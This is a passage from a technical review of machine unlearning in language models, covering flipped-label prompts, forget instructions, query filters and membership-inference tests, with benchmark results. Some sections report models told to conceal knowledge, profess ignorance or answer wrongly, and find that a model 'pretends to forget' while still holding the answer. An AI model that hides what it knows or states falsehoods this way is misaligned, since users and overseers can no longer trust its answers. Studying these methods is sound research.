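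Suppose that models that never saw Alice's record average 0.4, and that both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the models that trained on it average 2.2 without unlearning, a value of 2.2 is about 650 times as likely under their curve as under the other. If the prompt lowers their average to 0.5, the ratio at 0.5 is only 1.02, and the test is barely better than guessing. If the prompt pushes p down to 0.20, the average is about −1.4 and the ratio at −1.4 is roughly 600, so too much forgetting is almost as easy to detect as none.

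The main measure is the *true positive rate*, the share of unlearned cases that the test correctly identifies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. Random guessing would also identify 1 per cent of the unlearned cases, so a successful method should bring the rate down to 0.01.

Neyman and Pearson proved that no test with the same false positive rate can catch more cases than one based on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA-Forget only estimates that ratio, from two curves fitted to five models each. The rough estimate probably weakens the test and so makes any unlearning method it evaluates look more effective. Pawelczyk and colleagues also used ten shadow models to measure leakage before unlearning, so comparing leakage before and after is fairer than relying on the absolute values.

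### Results on Bloom and Llama-2

The experiments used Bloom, a family of multilingual models from 2022, and Llama-2, a 2023 family from Meta, both now several generations old. Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned the models on samples of 25,000 examples from each dataset. Most tasks were classification, such as judging whether a film or product review was positive or sorting news articles into four topics.

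The experiments tested forgetting 1, 5, 10 or 20 records at a time on a Bloom model with 1.1 billion weights. The prompt gave a lower true positive rate than gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons, and it always improved on doing nothing. Gradient ascent preserved more accuracy on new texts when there were few records to forget. At 20 records its accuracy dropped sharply, while accuracy with the prompt stayed about the same for all four sizes.

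Gradient ascent was a weak baseline. For requests to remove 5 or 10 records, it left the training records easier to detect than no unlearning at all. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried four learning rates for it and tuned the number of correct examples in their own method similarly, but they ran gradient ascent one record at a time. They tested no other competing method, so their result is little evidence of how the prompt would compare with a task vector or with the more stable training methods that came later.

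The method worked somewhat better on larger models. When deleting 10 examples from a set of film reviews, it reduced the true positive rate by 42 per cent in the smallest Bloom model (560 million weights) and by 54 per cent in the largest (7.1 billion). Llama-2 with seven billion weights also came close to random guessing. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that the method depends on how well a model learns from examples in its prompt, which would explain the trend.

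Question answering was harder. SQuAD is a dataset of questions about short passages of text, and the results on it were as follows.

| | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | True positive rate before | True positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 deletions | 72.0 | 68.7 | 0.0241 | 0.0183 |
| 10 deletions | 72.2 | 60.3 | 0.0247 | 0.0140 |

Relative to the 0.01 that guessing gives, the prompt removed about 73 per cent of the detectable leakage for 10 deletions and 41 per cent for 5. With 10 deletions, accuracy also fell by 12 points. Ten questions with wrong answers, followed by at most six with right ones, apparently led the model to answer other questions wrongly too.

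Even before any unlearning, the test could identify only about 2.5 per cent of the records at the 1 per cent false positive rate, so there was little to hide. The models had seen the data in just one pass of fine-tuning, and it is unclear from these experiments whether the method would work on a text that a model has memorized word for word, like the Harry Potter novels in MUSE.

An average can also hide the records that are most at risk. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that privacy tests on random samples understate leakage, because models memorize some records much more strongly than others. LiRA-Forget compares each forget set with its own pair of curves, but the published rates are averages. If Alice's record is unusual and the model memorized it well, it could still leak even when the average is low.

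### What the ablations rule out

An ablation changes or removes one part of a method to test whether that part matters. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran three ablations with the Bloom model with 1.1 billion weights, deleting a single film review each time.

**Correct label.** This variant kept the review in the prompt but gave it its true label. This made it easier for the test to detect that the model had been trained on the review than when the label was wrong. The method therefore doesn't work merely because the prompt contains examples or the review itself.

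**Random record.** They replaced the review to be forgotten with a random training review and gave that one a wrong label. At false positive rates of 1 per cent and below, this worked clearly worse than changing the label of the review to be forgotten. A wrong label therefore does more than make the model less sure of everything. But the difference appeared only at these low rates, so a general loss of confidence may still explain part of the effect.

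With only two correct examples, the prompt did more harm than good. It raised the AUC from 0.58 to 0.67, where 0.5 is random guessing, because the wrong label lowered the model's confidence too far. Four or six correct examples usually worked best.

Simple copying could partly explain the results of all these experiments. When the query is Alice's record, the same text appears a few lines earlier with "neutral" after it, and the model may partly repeat that label. This would lower its confidence in "positive" without making it resemble a model that was never trained on Alice's record. Testing a query with the same facts in different words would help to distinguish copying from a closer resemblance to such a model.

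The results on Bloom suggest that small models can follow flipped labels in a prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also reports that every model in its experiments learned flipped labels from the prompt, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. These findings differ from those of Jerry Wei and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that only large models changed their predictions to follow flipped labels.

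This ability can also work against the method. A model that fully follows the wrong label would be confident that Alice's score was neutral, when it should be unsure, as if it had never seen her record. For the method to work, the model must follow the label only partly, so the right number of correct examples could differ between models, and a developer would have to find it again after each upgrade.

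### Keeping deleted records in the prompt

To make the model forget Alice's record, the company has to keep the record and repeatedly send it to the model, which is an odd response to a deletion request. If the law requires the company to erase the record, the method fails however well the model's confidence matches. A rule such as "do not discuss Alice" would avoid storing her finances, although it would still contain her name.

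Putting the record in the prompt also creates a new way for it to leak. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes reconstruct part of a prompt from a model's outputs, and they leave open whether their method is vulnerable. The wrong label offers little protection. If there are only two possible labels, anyone who sees the prompt and knows how it was made can work out the true one. Alice's record has three possible scores, so "neutral" rules out only one, and the prompt still contains her correct name, net worth and zip code.

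An outsider may be able to detect changed labels without reading the prompt. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues studied a related technique that uses the prompt to change facts in a model's answers. They detected such changes from the ten most likely next tokens and their probabilities, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 80 per cent. They did not test changed labels, but a similar detector might reveal that somebody had asked for a record to be deleted.

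The prompt also grows with every request, and the model has to read all of it for each query. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured time and memory for Llama-2, and the model updated by gradient ascent needed 0.40 seconds per query.

| Records to forget | Seconds per query, with the prompt | Memory, with the prompt (GB) | Memory, gradient ascent (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 29.9 | 64.8 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 30.6 | 64.8 |
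| 10 | 0.99 | 31.9 | 68.9 |
| 20 | 1.64 | 34.2 | 68.9 |

With 20 records, each query takes about four times as long as with the updated model. Over a million queries, the extra 1.24 seconds per query add up to about 344 hours of processor time. Gradient ascent does most of its computation once, when it changes the weights.

The largest deletion request in the experiments covered twenty records, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say that their prompt design makes larger ones infeasible. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so space is less of a limit. But each query would still require extra computation, and many wrong labels could still make the answers to other queries worse, as they did on SQuAD. A service that receives thousands of deletion requests would have to choose which records to include for each query, so it would need a reliable way to tell which people a query concerns.

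Pawelczyk and colleagues present the method as a complement to changing the weights. It works through an API, where gradient ascent is impossible. It also needs about half as much memory as gradient ascent, so the seven-billion-weight version of Llama-2 fits on a processor with 32 GB instead of one with 80 GB. A company can also use the method as a temporary patch until it releases a retrained model.

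The last reply is the most persuasive. A patch used for a few weeks needs to cover only the requests that have arrived since the last release, which may be few enough to fit in the prompt. It would also let the company act before the legal deadline if retraining takes too long. But the method's memory advantage matters less to a large company, which can afford the bigger processor and will care more about the cost of millions of slower queries.

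Verifying the result takes much more computation than producing it. The main experiments with the 1.1-billion-weight Bloom model took about 1,800 hours of processor time, mostly to run the two unlearning methods over all the records. For Llama-2, fine-tuning the shadow models alone took about 48 hours for each size of request. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that this may be infeasible for large models. A customer with only query access can't fine-tune shadow models unless the provider offers that service, so the people who would find the method most useful may be unable to check that it worked.

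### Whether matched confidence is forgetting

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should use the word "unlearning" only for making a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely defined set of data. They class prompts like these as external filters, because the weights still contain whatever the model learned.

The changed-label method is in one respect closer to this strict definition than many methods that do change the weights, because Pawelczyk and colleagues start from specific training records and compare the result with models trained without them. Yoon and colleagues' formal definition also allows comparisons of behaviour instead of weights, so the method arguably qualifies.

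The evidence for that argument is thin, however, because LiRA-Forget measures only the model's confidence in the labels of the forgotten records. Training on Alice's record may also have changed how the model scores other people in her zip code. A retrained model would lack that influence, but the prompt leaves it in place and adds the false information that someone with Alice's finances has a neutral score, which could push her neighbours' scores in either direction. Such a change would barely affect average accuracy on new records.

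Yoon and colleagues make a similar point about skills. They imagine a model trained on unauthorized examples of mathematical reasoning. If the examples also improved its mathematics in general, blocking its answers to those particular problems achieves little. Changed labels would fail in the same way because they target individual answers.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes another gap in U-LiRA, a closely related test. U-LiRA models only the forgotten records and records that the model never saw, not those it should retain. LiRA-Forget makes the same two-way comparison. It would not reveal, for example, that the prompt had made the model unusually unsure about Bob.

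The approach is also harder to apply to long text. A label in these experiments is a single word, and most answers in SQuAD are short phrases. A film review has a clear wrong label, but it is unclear what a wrong version of a biography or a chapter of a novel should be. Pawelczyk and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues raise a related objection in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, that the approach may cause a model to hallucinate. They instead train a model to say that it has forgotten whatever the prompt marks for forgetting.

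### Later versions

*Visual In-Context Learning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) applied the idea more loosely to pictures. It gave the images in five categories new, wrong labels and counted how often the model answered with the new label. A model therefore scores higher for learning something false, whereas the original method fails if the model learns the wrong label too strongly.

*CAP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of in-context unlearning on recent models, including it as a baseline for its own method. It uses the WMDP questions to test dangerous knowledge, where guessing gives 25 per cent, and MMLU to test general knowledge. All figures are accuracy in per cent, before and after adding the prompt.

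| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 44.9 | 45.8 → 15.9 | 54.1 → 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.6 → 46.0 | 60.5 → 24.8 | 79.5 → 69.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.8 → 38.6 | 66.5 → 24.6 | 84.7 → 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.6 → 33.2 | 67.5 → 23.3 | 84.5 → 79.9 |

The prompt clearly has a strong effect on much larger models, including GPT-4.1, whose weights are not public. This supports the claim that the method works through an API. The two largest models also lost less general knowledge than the two smaller ones. But accuracy on biology stayed well above chance in all four models, and Zephyr's score on cybersecurity fell far below chance. Like CLIP's below-chance score on handwritten digits, Zephyr's score suggests that the model kept some trace of the knowledge, unless it often failed to give a valid answer.

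Wang and colleagues did not replicate the original experiment. Their models had learned the WMDP material from many sources in their original training, so there was no particular record to delete, and the study had no retrained model for comparison. Their printed sample prompt also includes a statement that the labels of the examples to forget are intentionally flipped. A capable model could use this hint, which was not in the original prompt, to infer the true labels.

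Wang and colleagues also found that the forgetting weakened when they reworded the questions or changed their form. They attribute this to the fixed examples, which do not cover such variations. We would expect this if the method relies partly on a close match between the query and an example in the prompt.

By 2026, "in-context unlearning" no longer always meant changing labels. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses the term for a prompt with six questions about an author, each followed by a refusal. The examples change with the author in the query. This prompt teaches the model to refuse, and a refusal is easy to distinguish from the uncertain guess of a model that has never heard of the author. Results for this version are therefore little evidence of whether changing labels can make a model behave like a retrained one.

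In *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024) tried to overcome the limit on the number of records. They trained 10 to 50 artificial tokens, each a list of numbers that the model processes like a word, and used these instead of listing the records. The tokens push the model towards labels such as "unknown" on the forget set while keeping its other answers correct. The forget sets contained between 900 and 5,081 items, but the length of the prompt doesn't depend on their size.

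The prompt no longer has to include the deleted records, but training the tokens requires gradients from the model, so the method no longer works through an ordinary API. Bhaila and colleagues also expect accuracy to fall on similar reviews that the model never trained on, such as others that mention the same people. A model retrained without the deleted records would probably still classify most of those correctly, so the method is closer to blocking a subject than to deleting particular records.

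Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*, consider a developer who adapts a model to a task by putting examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The examples never enter the weights, so deleting Alice's record means leaving it out of the prompt, and the result is exactly the model that would have existed without it. But the developer has to choose this method before using her data, and it can't remove a record that the model has already trained on.

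## Instructions that tell the model to forget

A developer can also leave out the examples and tell the model what to forget. The instruction is usually a sentence or two that the developer places before every question, hidden from the user. Unlike the changed-label method, it needs no copy of the deleted records, and it can cover a whole subject, such as a series of novels. The model must recognize which questions fall under the subject and answer them as if it lacked the knowledge.

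### The experiments of 2024

In 2024, Thaker and colleagues tested whether elaborate fine-tuning methods did any better than simply instructing the model to forget. They used models that are now several generations old and didn't adapt the wording of the instructions to each model.

Their Harry Potter instruction told the model to answer "as if you never knew about it" and not to tell anyone that it had unlearned anything. They gave five models 300 prompts about the books, and GPT-4 rated each reply from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the series. The instruction halved Llama-2-7B's score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. With the instruction, Llama-2-13B scored lower than that fine-tuned model, and GPT-4 scored lower than every version of Llama-2.

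The replies help explain the difference. Llama-2-7B responded to the instruction by role-playing. Asked which potion lets the drinker look like someone else, it wrote that it wasn't sure it had ever heard of that, added some stage directions, and then answered "Polyjuice Potion". GPT-4 typically replied that it had no information about the headmaster or the hospital in question. Its published failures all came from prompts that name nothing from the books. For example, it continued a description of a castle with moving staircases and talking portraits. It also correctly guessed that a room with dim crimson light was for divination lessons, though a model that had never been trained on the books might have guessed the same.

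On TOFU, the instruction did not change the answers. After fine-tuning on the benchmark, the model usually recited the answers word for word. This training may have taught it to do so regardless of what came before the question, though Thaker and colleagues did not test that explanation.

For WMDP, the instruction was "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes RMU, the method that scrambles activations, for comparison.

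| | No instruction | Instruction | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 48.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 39.8 | 28.2 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 39.0 | 45.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 46.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 33.0 | 49.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 66.0 | 45.0 |

The model lost 15 points on dangerous biology and 12 on general knowledge, so the forgetting was hardly selective. The largest fall in the table is in college computer science, which has little to do with weapons, while accuracy did not fall on computer security, which is much closer to the forbidden material. The model seems to have given more wrong answers without limiting them well to the questions it was meant to get wrong.

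Llama-2-7B also did worse on unrelated questions with the Harry Potter instruction. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday description, fell from 0.577 to 0.189, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among the four options. Its scores on two other tests, ARC-challenge and OpenBookQA, hardly changed. Thaker and colleagues suspect that these models are very sensitive to how a question is put. The instruction didn't change the weights, so the model had lost no knowledge, but a user would still have received the worse answers.

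The method therefore depends on the model following the instruction and recognizing what it covers. Llama-2-7B often failed to follow the instruction. GPT-4 mostly followed it but missed some passages that only a reader of the books would recognize.

### Tests on newer models

Smaller models have become better at following such instructions. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B the first sentence of Thaker and colleagues' Harry Potter instruction. On Harry Potter questions, word overlap with the right answers fell from 32.1 to 2.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, while overlap on questions about other subjects fell only from 84.3 to 80.1. The paper reports MMLU accuracy of 61.46 per cent both with and without the instruction. Such an exact match suggests that the researchers ran MMLU without the instruction both times, so the result is weak evidence that the instruction doesn't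 lower MMLU accuracy.

TOFU is still difficult. *GUARD* (2025) tested an instruction on six models that had learned about the invented authors and had to forget two of those authors. The instruction said that the question involved sensitive content and that the model should avoid giving related knowledge. The table shows the word overlap between the models' answers and the true answers, from 0 to 1.

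| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

The instruction's effect ranges from none to far too much. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the smallest model, Phi-1.5, changed most. Llama-3.2-3B, which followed the Harry Potter instruction well, barely responded here. The instruction was worded differently, which may be why, but the result also fits the idea that fine-tuning on TOFU makes a model less responsive to instructions.

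The test was also easier than real use. Scores on the retained authors were identical to four decimal places with and without the instruction, so someone must have sorted the questions beforehand and added the instruction only to those about forgotten authors.

On the News part of MUSE, the instruction lowered verbatim memorization from 58.4 to 15.4, below the retrained model's 20.8. Knowledge memorization fell from 63.9 to 47.9, about halfway to the retrained model's 33.1. Privacy leakage barely changed, from −99.8 to −99.6 per cent, so a membership test could still detect that the model had been trained on the articles even though it had stopped reciting them.

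### Forgetting everything after a date

Some researchers want a model to forget everything after a certain date so that they can test its forecasts. If it has already read the share prices of 2015, "predicting" them proves nothing. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested instructions of this kind on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, with three sorts of question:

- **Direct facts**, such as who was president of the United States at the cutoff date. The instruction succeeded in 82.5 per cent of cases.
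- **Word meanings**, such as what "TikTok" meant in about 2010. It succeeded in 70.0 per cent. This is less impressive than it looks, because any shift towards the older meaning counted as success, and a random shift would pass about half the time.
- **Facts that depend on a later event.** A model with a cutoff in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because it can't know that a pandemic will delay them. It succeeded in only 19.2 per cent.

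The last group is difficult because the question doesn't mention the event to be forgotten. The model has to detect that its usual answer depends on that event. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were much better at this. With the same instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 72.3 per cent of cases and OpenAI's o3 in 47.8 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 14.4 per cent for GPT-4o.

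Asking an ordinary model to reason can have the opposite effect. When Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to the instruction in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, GPT-4o's success rate on these questions fell from 50.5 to 25.1 per cent. They suspect that the steps bring up the events the model should ignore. Having the model restate its cutoff in one short sentence before answering raised the success rate to 64.6 per cent.

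The two studies report different success rates for the plain instruction. Asai and colleagues scored GPT-4o by whether its answer changed, as the earlier study had, and found that it succeeded in 56.7 per cent of cases, compared with 14.4 per cent in the earlier study. Part of the gap may be because they kept only questions that all their models could answer without the instruction. Comparisons within each study are more reliable than the absolute figures.

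They also built a simpler test from 900 wars, battles and other events that Llama-3.3-70B could date correctly. They set a cutoff at or before the year of each event and asked whether it had ever occurred, so the right answer was no. The plain instruction succeeded in only 72.0 per cent of cases, even though each question named the event to be forgotten. The success rate rose to 89.5 per cent when the model first restated its cutoff and then recalled a relevant dated fact.

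### Training a model to obey

Takashiro and colleagues train the model to follow forget instructions instead of relying on its general tendency to follow instructions. Each instruction puts the item to forget between two special markers, and the question follows. For example, when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should reply "forgot" if "Paris" is between the markers, but answer "Paris" as usual if "Japan" is there instead. A company could then have the model withhold information about a project from outside consultants and still discuss it with staff.

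The main training data are TOFU's questions about real authors, some with the correct author between the markers and some with an unrelated one. If u is the marked item, q the question and r the right answer, the loss is

L = −Σ log P("forgot" | u, q) − Σ log P(r | u, q),

where the first sum covers the questions to withhold and the second covers the questions to answer. A model that gives "forgot" a probability of 0.9 when it should, and the right answer 0.8 when it should, has a loss of about 0.33 on that pair of questions. A model that almost always outputs "forgot" might give these 0.99 and 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. The second sum therefore prevents the model from learning to withhold everything. Training took about ten minutes on four or eight processors.

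The *forget* score is the percentage of withheld questions to which the model replies "forgot". The *retain* score is the percentage of permitted questions that it answers correctly. The items marked in the tests had not been marked in training, so the model could not rely on memorizing which ones to withhold.

| Model | Authors, forget | Authors, retain | World facts, forget | World facts, retain |
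|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85.0 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 42.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 100.0 | 80.0 | 89.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.0 | 75.0 | 46.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, untrained, five examples in the prompt | 90.0 | 25.0 | 95.7 | 6.8 |

The scores for authors come in steps of 5 points, so each is probably based on only 20 questions. Another table in the same paper gives Llama-2-7B scores of 95 and 85 with the same kind of training, a difference of only a few answers. The world facts are a harder test because the models had trained only on authors. Both Llama models answered fewer than half of the permitted questions correctly, and Mistral withheld fewer than half of the forbidden answers.

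Training on questions about the lives of famous people transferred even less well. Llama-2-7B scored 93.0 and 63.0 on new questions of that kind, but 28.4 and 0.0 on RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting real-world knowledge.

Takashiro and colleagues also report that a plain instruction without examples scores zero on every measure. This is weak evidence about instructions in general, because their instruction never mentioned the word "forgot", which the forget score requires. A fairer comparison is the untrained model with five examples, which withheld answers about as often as the trained model but also failed on most of the questions it should have answered.

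### What the model's layers contain

A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into a word. Takashiro and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that applies the same conversion to earlier layers' outputs. It shows roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped at each of those layers.

In the Eiffel Tower example, the lens showed "Paris" inside the model whether the marked word was "Paris" or "Japan". When the marked word was "Paris", "forgot" appeared only in the last layer, at the very end of the prompt. Takashiro and colleagues conclude that language models "pretend to forget".

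This is suppression, which we could tell without the lens because the same weights produce the answer when someone marks a different word. The lens also shows that the model can still compute the answer in the same run in which it withholds it, so someone able to inspect its activations might read the answer there.

The results for the whole test sets are less striking than the example. Takashiro and colleagues counted the layers in which the lens's top prediction was the right answer. By their formula, the trained Llama-2-7B averaged 0.03 of its 32 layers per question about authors and 0.14 per question about world facts. The highest average for any model was 0.42, so for most questions the right answer was not the top prediction in any layer.

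A low count is not evidence of removal either. In one variant, they trained only the last layer of Llama-2-7B and got a count of 0.00, which they describe as aggressive forgetting. But training left all the earlier layers unchanged, so whatever knowledge those layers held was still there, and the lens did not detect it.

Zhong and colleagues build the instruction's effect into the weights, so there is no prompt to remove. They ran Llama-3.2-3B with the Harry Potter instruction and recorded its scores for the 1,000 most likely first tokens of each reply. Then they trained a copy to give the same scores without the instruction. The training used 100 questions about the books and 100 about other subjects, and needed no answers. The copy's overlap with the right answers was 4.3, and its score on other subjects was 78.3, both close to the results with the instruction.

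The choice of instruction still mattered. When the instruction told the model to answer no questions at all, the copy's overlap on Harry Potter was 15.7 and its score on other subjects fell to 50.5. Because the training covers only the first token, the copy may mainly have learned to begin its replies like refusals. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a model has lost knowledge or merely declines to use it.

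### Refusing, answering wrongly and professing ignorance

One of TOFU's invented authors, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, has a father who is a civil engineer. *GUARD* lists the replies different versions of Llama-2-7B gave when asked about the father's profession. The retrained model, whose training data didn't mention the family, answered that he was a respected teacher. A model trained to refuse replied that it wasn't sure it could help. After gradient ascent, the model repeatedly produced a fragment of a word.

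The retrained model, the standard of perfect forgetting, thus gave a fluent, false answer. A wrong answer may be the closest match to a retrained model, and it doesn't reveal that anything was deleted. But it also gives the user no warning, and a false statement about a real person's job or health could do more harm than the true one. Methods that change the weights often produce such answers. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three of these methods as replacing the forgotten fact with a fabricated answer, and Thaker and colleagues found that fine-tuning produced more invented answers than prompting did. Some methods produce obvious nonsense instead. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) shows a model edited with RMU repeating "den" many times in answer to a question about an author, although the prompt contained the correct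 answer.

Deliberately wrong answers can also give away the right one. Suppose a model obeys the WMDP instruction perfectly and picks one of the three wrong options at random. Someone who keeps asking the same question will see all three wrong options after 5.5 attempts on average, and the remaining option is correct.

A **refusal** is more honest than misinformation, and Zhong and colleagues prefer it because the user learns that the model won't help and can look elsewhere. But it also reveals that there is a rule about the subject. If a model refuses to discuss one private person but talks normally about others, the refusal suggests that this person asked for deletion. Refusing can also lower forget quality, since a model retrained without the data would guess. When *GUARD* replaced every answer about the forgotten authors with "I'm not sure", word overlap fell to zero, but Falcon3-7B's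 forget quality also fell, from 0.0067 to 0.0000005.

The word "forgot" can reveal even more. The model from Takashiro and colleagues is meant to output it only when the marked item is the answer, so anyone who knows what the company has marked can infer the answer. In longer replies, the model can also leave things out without comment. When asked to name and describe the three cities known for the Colosseum, the Eiffel Tower and the Statue of Liberty, it described only Rome and New York, an easy omission to notice because the question asked for three cities.

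**Professing ignorance** reveals the least when the subject is obscure. Most models contain nothing about most private people, so "I have no information about her" is unremarkable. The same statement from GPT-4 about the headmaster of Hogwarts is much less believable, and a user could reasonably conclude that someone has interfered with the model. The statement is also untrue as long as the model contains the knowledge, and Thaker and colleagues explicitly instructed the model to conceal it. For someone who wants their data deleted, professing ignorance may still be the best of the three responses, because a refusal would draw attention to them and a wrong answer could spread falsehoods about them. A publisher or a safety team has less to hide and can usually let the model refuse openly.

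## Choosing which queries the instruction applies to

An instruction that precedes every question also changes the answers to unrelated questions, which is why the WMDP instruction lowered the model's general-knowledge score by 12 points. The problem gets worse as forgetting requests accumulate, because a longer list gives the model more text to process and more entries that it could wrongly match to a question.

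A filter can first check whether a query concerns the material to be forgotten, and apply the instruction only if it does. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such filters as a way to make prompting more efficient, but they also protect answers to unrelated queries, which is at least as important.

### Filters before and after the model

Thaker and colleagues tested several filters alongside their instructions. On TOFU, a second model read the target model's answer and judged whether it contained information about anyone on a list of forgotten authors. If it did, the system withheld the answer. They used GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B as the second model, and also tried a small classifier trained on TOFU and a plain search for the authors' names. The table shows the percentage of answers about forgotten authors that the system withheld, and the percentage of questions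 about retained authors that it answered correctly.

| Filter | 2 authors, withheld | 2 authors, answered | 10 authors, withheld | 10 authors, answered | 20 authors, withheld | 20 authors, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.0 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 92.2 | 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.5 | 75.3 | 99.5 | 9.9 | 92.5 | 21.2 |
| Trained classifier | 97 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 93 |
| Name search | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 92 | 100 |

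Llama-2-7B blocked about a quarter of the answers it should have let through when its list had two names, and about nine-tenths when the list had ten. Thaker and colleagues leave open whether the length of the list or the particular names caused this. The classifier avoided the problem, but they had to train a new one for each forget set. GPT-4 handled the list well, perhaps because it had written the TOFU biographies. A hospital using GPT-4 this way would have to send patients' data to an outside company.

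On the 1 per cent task, which has two authors to forget, the name search made no mistakes and beat every other filter. The benchmark makes this easy because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author and asks only about that author, so a program can sort the questions without understanding them. Real questions often describe a person without giving a name. Thaker and colleagues conclude that benchmarks need connections between their items that make the sorting harder. They also found that the name search leaves the truth ratio undefined, because most of the paraphrased true answers contain the author's name, and the filter gives those answers a probability of zero, which the ratio then divides by.

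An output filter doesn't work on WMDP because each answer is a single letter. Thaker and colleagues therefore filtered the questions, using Llama-2-7B in two steps. The first step checked whether a question dealt with topics such as biology or computer science. If it did, the second step checked whether the question would suit a general college exam. If it wouldn't, the system instructed the main model to give a random incorrect answer.

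This removed most of the side effects. Compared with the permanent instruction, accuracy on MMLU rose from 46.1 to 56.6 per cent, close to the original score, and accuracy in college computer science rose from 33.0 to 54.0 per cent. But the model forgot hardly any more than before, as its accuracy on dangerous biology fell only from 48.7 to 47.5 per cent.

### Refusal rules written from the forget set

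A person had to write the list of names or the screening questions for these filters. In *ICCU* (In-Context Continual Unlearning), Pan and Wang (2026) have a language model write the rules. "Continual" means that unlearning requests keep arriving while the model is in use. The system prepares for each request in four steps.

1. Convert every item in the forget set into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
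2. Group the embeddings into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm, and record the centre of each cluster.
3. Show a language model some examples from one cluster and have it write a single rule, in plain English, for recognizing such requests. Repeat this for every cluster.
4. Keep the centres and the rules, and delete the data.

One rule from WMDP, for example, covers requests for "detailed instructions for synthesizing hazardous chemical or biological agents".

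When a query x arrives, the system computes its embedding e and the average distance from e to the k nearest centres:

d(x) = (1/k) Σ (1 − e·c),

where the sum runs over those k centres c. All the lists have length 1, so e·c is the cosine similarity. Pan and Wang use k = 1, which reduces the formula to one minus the similarity to the nearest centre. If d(x) is above a threshold τ, the model answers normally and never sees a rule. Otherwise the system fetches the three rules whose centres are nearest and has the model judge whether the query matches any of them. If it does, the system refuses.

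For each request, the method finds the distance from the nearest centre that covers 95 per cent of the request's own items. It sets τ to the largest of these distances so far.

If τ is 0.35 and the nearest centre comes from a cluster of questions about Jaime Vasquez, the TOFU question "What is the date of birth of the author Jaime Vasquez?" might have a similarity of 0.84 and a distance of 0.16. This distance is below the threshold, so the model runs the second check, matches the query to a rule about Vasquez, and the system refuses. The same question about a retained author might have a similarity of 0.70 because the wording is nearly identical. Its distance of 0.30 is also below the threshold, but the model should find no matching rule and answer. A question about the boiling point of water might have a distance of 0.90, so the model would answer it without a rule check.

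The developer can also save computation by combining the rule check and the answer in one call to the model. On TOFU, the model then writes a verdict followed by an answer "as if no rules existed". If the verdict is yes, the software replaces the answer with "I don't know." So the model may write out the forgotten fact, and only the software keeps it from the user.

### How well the rules detect forgotten subjects

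Pan and Wang compared their system with the two-step filter that Thaker and colleagues used on WMDP. The table shows the percentage of questions refused, which should be high for WMDP and low for MMLU.

| Model and filter | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, older filter | 47.0 | 59.6 | 75.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, ICCU | 96.0 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, older filter | 39.5 | 63.7 | 32.8 | 14.5 |
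| Llama-3-8B, ICCU | 96.8 | 97.1 | 93.4 | 3.1 |

The improvement is large, but the comparison favoured ICCU. Its clusters and rules appear to come from the same WMDP questions used in the test, while the older filter was built without them. This overlap is reasonable for a deletion request, where the company knows exactly which data to forget, but it is a serious weakness for dangerous knowledge, because a malicious user will ask new questions.

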